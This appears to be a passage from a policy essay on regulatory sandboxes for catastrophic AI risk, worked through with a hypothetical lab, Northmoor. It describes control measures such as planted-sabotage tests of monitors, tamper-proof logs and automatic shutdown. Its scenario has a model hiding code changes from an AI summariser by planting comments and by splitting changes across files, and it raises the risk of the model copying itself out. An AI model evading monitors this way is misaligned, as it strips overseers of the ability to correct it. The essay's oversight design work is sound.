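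Claudio Novelli and colleagues divide a sandbox into the phases before, during and after testing, according to Marcelin. Before the test, the designers decide who is eligible. During it, they decide how realistic the test should be and how closely it should replicate ordinary oversight. Afterwards, they decide how a system leaves the sandbox and whether its formal safety assessment can be shortened. Novelli's team had the EU's AI Act in mind, so the system under test is normally on its way to market. A sandbox for a catastrophic hazard would also need a decision beforehand about whether to run the test at all, and prohibition as a possible outcome afterwards.

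In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes supervising frontier AI the way central banks supervise risks to the whole financial system. Before 2008, bank regulators focused on whether each bank was sound and largely missed risks that many banks shared. Mehta thinks AI governance has the same gap. For example, a trick that defeats the safeguards of one company's AI agent may also work on similar agents elsewhere, and no single company would see the pattern. Under this plan, a government clearinghouse would collect reports from every frontier developer and send them to expert groups that had already prepared a response. A company would also have to add safeguards as its models became more powerful, much as a bank must hold more capital against riskier loans.

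The plan covers AI that companies use internally, which the EU's sandboxes largely miss. It is still an outline that Mehta has not tested, and Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several places. Regulators can audit a bank's balance sheet, but "AI capital" is much harder to verify. A central bank can also lend to failing banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent for an AI system that has already spread.

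The campaign group ControlAI does aim at extinction-level risk. It proposes three tiers of licence for powerful AI and a ban on certain capabilities, such as unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement. The scheme is more concerned with deciding who may do dangerous work than with testing how the danger arises. A short search found no detailed regulatory sandbox aimed at existential-scale hazards, though one may exist. Anyone designing one today would have to build it from these proposals and the precedents in the seven cases.

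### Deciding whether to run the experiment

Suppose a frontier AI company called Northmoor wants its newest model to take over much of its research. The model would write code, run experiments around the clock and train its own successor, while employees read daily summaries. The main fear is that the model would hide a harmful change in its successor, or copy itself onto computers outside the company, and that nobody could then correct it.

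A board would decide whether Northmoor may run each test. The board should be separate from the office that runs the sandbox, since an office that needs participants has a reason to approve tests. It would ask whether the danger has causes that show up at small scale, whether Northmoor can contain the test, whether the results would apply outside the test and who would act on them. It would then compare the risk of testing, including similar tests at other companies, with the risk of leaving the hazard untested.

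Northmoor's application puts the chance of an escape at one in 100,000. The board members may not be able to check that figure. Judges faced the same difficulty when opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court claiming that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, describes why outsiders struggle with such disputes. Only a small group of experts understands the science, and they are often the people the court is supposed to control. The probability may also be impossible to calculate.

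Arvidsson's solution is to judge how reliable the risk assessment is, without trying to settle the science or the odds. Reviewers would look for weak theory and faulty work, and for signs that the scientists or their organisation were biased, careless or too ready to believe good news. In Northmoor's case, they might find that the employees who calculated the figure will receive bonuses if the project goes ahead. They might also find that the calculation relies on the model behaving normally in tests, even though it can often tell when it is being tested.

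Arvidsson does not want a poor assessment to lead to an automatic ban. That is sensible for a court that considers all kinds of research, but a sandbox for the worst hazards should refuse a test until the applicant has fixed the assessment. A six-month delay costs Northmoor money and might let a competitor get ahead, but the company can recover from both.

The board rejects the plan to let the model train its successor, because a hidden change in the successor could outlast the test. It permits a narrower experiment in which the model does research on small models that nobody will use, inside a data centre with no outside connection. ControlAI might object even to this, since research that improves AI is a step towards self-improvement. The board's answer would depend on whether companies are already letting models do such work unsupervised. If they are, a contained test adds little danger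 and could reveal a good deal.

### Three gates for Northmoor

The company would have to meet safety thresholds before the model could do more. The regulator would set these thresholds in advance, unlike in Utah, where officials decide what is safe enough after seeing the results.

| Stage | What the model may do | Evidence needed to pass the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose experiments, which people run | Monitors catch 300 planted acts of sabotage in a row |
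| 2 | Run experiments on small models | Testers try hard to make the model tamper with its records and fail, using methods that work on a model trained to tamper |
| 3 | Run longer experiments, with people checking a sample | The same results again, and an explanation for any behaviour that nobody predicted |

In the first stage, outside testers secretly add harmful changes to the code that the monitors review. If the monitors catch 300 in a row, they probably miss fewer than 1% of such changes. This tests the monitors, so it doesn't matter whether the model can tell that it is in a test. But people wrote the planted changes, and a very capable model might write subtler ones. The second stage therefore tests the model itself.

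Mehta suggests a way to set the limits. A model's "effective compute-at-risk" would be:

computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1. Reach measures how many users and other computer systems the model could affect. Suppose Northmoor trained its model with 10²⁷ operations, and the model has an autonomy of 0.8 but a reach of 0.0001 because it runs in a sealed building. It would score 8 × 10²². A simple chatbot trained with a thousandth as many operations, with an autonomy of 0.2 and a reach of 0.5, would score 10²³ and so look more dangerous.

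To avoid this, Mehta would set a minimum reach for any very capable model, so that nobody treats it as harmless just because it is in a sandbox. With a minimum of 0.05, Northmoor's model would score 4 × 10²⁵, or 400 times as much as the chatbot. This is a good correction, but the 0.05 is invented and nobody knows the right number. If the model escaped, its reach might also go from almost nothing to almost everything within hours. Northmoor's safety would depend much more on the data centre's containment than on the score.

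A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. Mehta's illustrative weights for access run from 1 for complete access down to 0.2 for people who can only send the model questions. Suppose the regulator gives Northmoor's own employees a weight of 0.3 for independence and outsiders a weight of 1. Then 1,000 hours of testing would count as:

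- 300 hours if employees did it with complete access
- 200 hours if outsiders could only ask questions
- 1,000 hours if outsiders had complete access

Counting testing hours would encourage Northmoor to give outside testers access. But hours measure only the effort spent on testing, and Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer, so the gates should depend on what the testers found.

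Companies will also try to improve their scores without reducing the risk. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions when they calculated how risky their own loans were. International rules now limit the benefit by preventing a bank's own method from bringing its total risk figure below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta wants a standard method for AI too, along with outside audits.

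### Who watches, and who can stop it

METR has access to Anthropic at the company's invitation, and the FCA's sandbox relied heavily on what firms reported. For Northmoor, the regulator would choose the monitors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, so Northmoor could not replace a monitor whose findings it disliked. The regulator would also need its own machine-learning experts to check what the monitors and the company told it.

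The monitors need records that neither Northmoor nor its model can alter. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish prototype with some of the right features. One part of the system runs the AI, and a separate part handles permissions and approvals. It also keeps approval decisions and activity logs as evidence that later users can examine. But its designers built it for companies and universities to try out AI together, not to contain a model that might be working against them. Northmoor's logs would have to go to separate machines that accept new entries but never let anyone change old ones.

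An official at the regulator could shut the data centre down at any hour without asking Northmoor. Some events, such as an attempt to open an outside connection, would trigger a shutdown automatically. Mehta similarly wants controls to tighten at once when a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities. The official would have legal protection for a shutdown made in good faith, because someone who might have to justify a loss of $2 million a day to the company would otherwise be tempted to delay.

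In the fourth month, during stage 2, a monitor notices that Northmoor's model has begun adding comments to files that make another AI system skip them. Employees rely on that system to summarise each day's code. The skipped files look harmless, and nobody can tell whether the model meant to hide them, but the official stops the test anyway. Nothing has left the building, so the mistake can still be studied with little harm done. If the model had already copied itself elsewhere, switching off the data centre would not have stopped it.

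A government could misuse this power. Mehta lists surveillance, pressure on companies to build backdoors, and retaliation against companies that fall out of political favour. After a shutdown, the regulator would therefore have to give written reasons within days, and Northmoor could appeal to a court while the machines stayed off. The regulator could use information from the test only for safety, and its powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them. Few of these restraints applied when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

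### Reporting what happened

Northmoor would like to keep the incident quiet, and under existing practice it often could. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* notes that a sandbox's final report may go only to government. To enter this sandbox, every participant would have to agree to publish its main findings, so Northmoor would have agreed before anyone knew what the findings were. It would also have to report near misses, including the hidden files.

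Some findings are dangerous to publish. The exact wording of the comments would help anyone who wanted to fool a similar summariser, so the report would have two versions. The public version would say that the model's code had evaded a monitoring system for nine days, what kind of safeguard had failed and how the monitor found out. Officials with security clearance and any other company that used the same summariser would also receive the wording. A panel with no stake in the project would decide what to withhold. It would review each decision after a fixed period, because companies and governments can easily call an embarrassing fact dangerous.

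This rule works less well in biology. Readers of the mousepox paper could learn something important just from its finding that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. If an experiment's main result would be dangerous even when stated in one sentence, editing the paper won't remove the danger, and the board should count that against allowing the experiment.

### Liability for what insurance can cover

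Northmoor would stay liable for any damage during the test and would have to carry insurance. Developers in the EU's sandboxes are liable too, and critics say this could keep them away, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). In a sandbox for hazards this large, some deterrence is welcome. The insurer would also have a financial reason to inspect the data centre.

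But liability works badly for the largest harms. Suppose the test has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so Northmoor should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. If the company has only $50 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 million. It would have a financial reason to spend at most $5 million on removing the risk, which is 0.5% of the full expected loss.

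The regulator could charge the full $1 billion in advance only if somebody could estimate the odds, and the board has already found Northmoor's estimate unreliable. Insurance can cover a leak of customer data or a damaged power grid, but the sandbox has to rely on the prior decision, the gates and the containment for other harms.

### An ending that can be a ban

Northmoor replaces the summariser and repeats stage 2. Two months later, the model avoids scrutiny again, this time by splitting a change across many small files. The regulator ends the test.

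Brennen and Perault propose testing a new product and a new rule at the same time, so that lawmakers find out whether the rule works before they make it permanent. Suppose the regulator had done this in stage 2, requiring people to read all of the code for a randomly chosen half of the experiments and only the summaries and a sample for the rest. If full reading exposed the hidden changes within a day on average, and the lighter rule took nine days, the regulator would have a reason to require full reading.

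It therefore bans companies from letting such models do AI research unless people read all the code. The ban lasts two years and the regulator can renew it. Northmoor can apply again with a better method of supervision. It must also carry out the retirement plan it filed before the test, which lists who will delete each copy of the model and which other projects depend on it. Mehta proposes similar plans, modelled on the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could close without causing a crisis.

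The ban has to cover every company. If it applied only to Northmoor, competitors that had avoided the sandbox could continue the banned work, and nobody would volunteer for the next test. For the same reason, entry has to be compulsory for anyone doing this kind of work. This would resemble a licensing scheme, but it would still have a time limit and a requirement to produce findings. If the regulator learned enough to write permanent rules, it could close the sandbox.

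### Four objections

A sandbox might speed up the dangerous work. Firms in the FCA's sandbox may have found it easier to raise money, and Northmoor would get expert attention and a clear legal path. The rules could also change how companies behave outside the sandbox. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats such reactions as one of the main difficulties in regulating new technology, alongside extreme but unlikely risks. Mehta warns that if companies expect stricter rules once models reach a certain level, they may race to get there first or conceal their progress.

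The sandbox could reduce this effect by barring Northmoor from using the results in products until the test ended, and by telling monitors to report dangers without helping to improve the model. Northmoor's researchers would still learn from the work, which is acceptable if the company would otherwise do the same research with less supervision. The objection succeeds if nobody would do the research without the sandbox, so for now it rules out a sandbox for making mirror bacteria.

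Admission might also look like official approval. Brown and Piroska, critics of the FCA's sandbox cited by Brennen and Perault, call it "riskwashing" when a regulator goes through the motions of assessing a product and so makes it seem safer than it is. Some participants in that sandbox told the consultancy Deloitte that customers might take membership as a sign of quality. Allen raises a related concern about governments "picking winners", since firms outside a sandbox may find it harder to compete.

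Compulsory entry would remove most of the prestige, because being in the sandbox would show only that a company was doing dangerous work. The regulator could also forbid Northmoor to mention the test in advertisements. Officials may also reassure themselves, which is a harder problem. Mehta concedes that scores and tiers borrowed from banking could give "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make them useful in finance. Officials could partly remedy this by stating in every report how large a danger the test could have missed.

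Countries may compete to offer the loosest terms. A *Financial Times* columnist quoted by Brennen and Perault says they did this with financial sandboxes, and Ahern and Marcelin fear the same in the EU. Northmoor could threaten to move to a country that would let it skip the second gate.

Mehta would copy bank regulation, in which an international committee sets minimum standards, national supervisors apply them, and countries recognise each other's decisions. Export controls would put pressure on countries that refused. Mehta thinks even a common baseline among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a lot. That seems plausible for frontier AI while it depends on enormous data centres, which few countries have. It is less convincing for biology, where a dangerous experiment might need only one good laboratory. Even for AI, Datasphere finds little collaboration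 between countries on sandboxes so far.

The last objection is that people outside the test would bear risks they never accepted. Northmoor's shareholders would gain if its research succeeded, but an escape could harm anyone. Existing sandboxes have this fault on a smaller scale. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, complained that a British plan for AI sandboxes did not meaningfully involve the people affected, even though the tests might relax protections for them. Brennen and Perault point out that it may be impossible to get every member of the public to consent to a policy experiment.

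A legislature could approve the rules instead, and members of the public could sit on the board, as residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for recombinant DNA. Even some developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes rather than be left to any one company. But democratic approval does little good if nobody has worked out what the public is approving. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's plans and found that they described preemption, under which federal law would override state law, in far more detail than how to measure risks or who would assess them.

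Bystanders also bear the risk if companies do the same work without a sandbox, and they have even less say in it. This is a good reply when the work is already under way, as it is with AI research, but it doesn't justify a government creating a new danger for other people. Foreigners and people not yet born would have no vote on Northmoor's test, so the board should allow it only if leaving the hazard untested would put them in greater danger.
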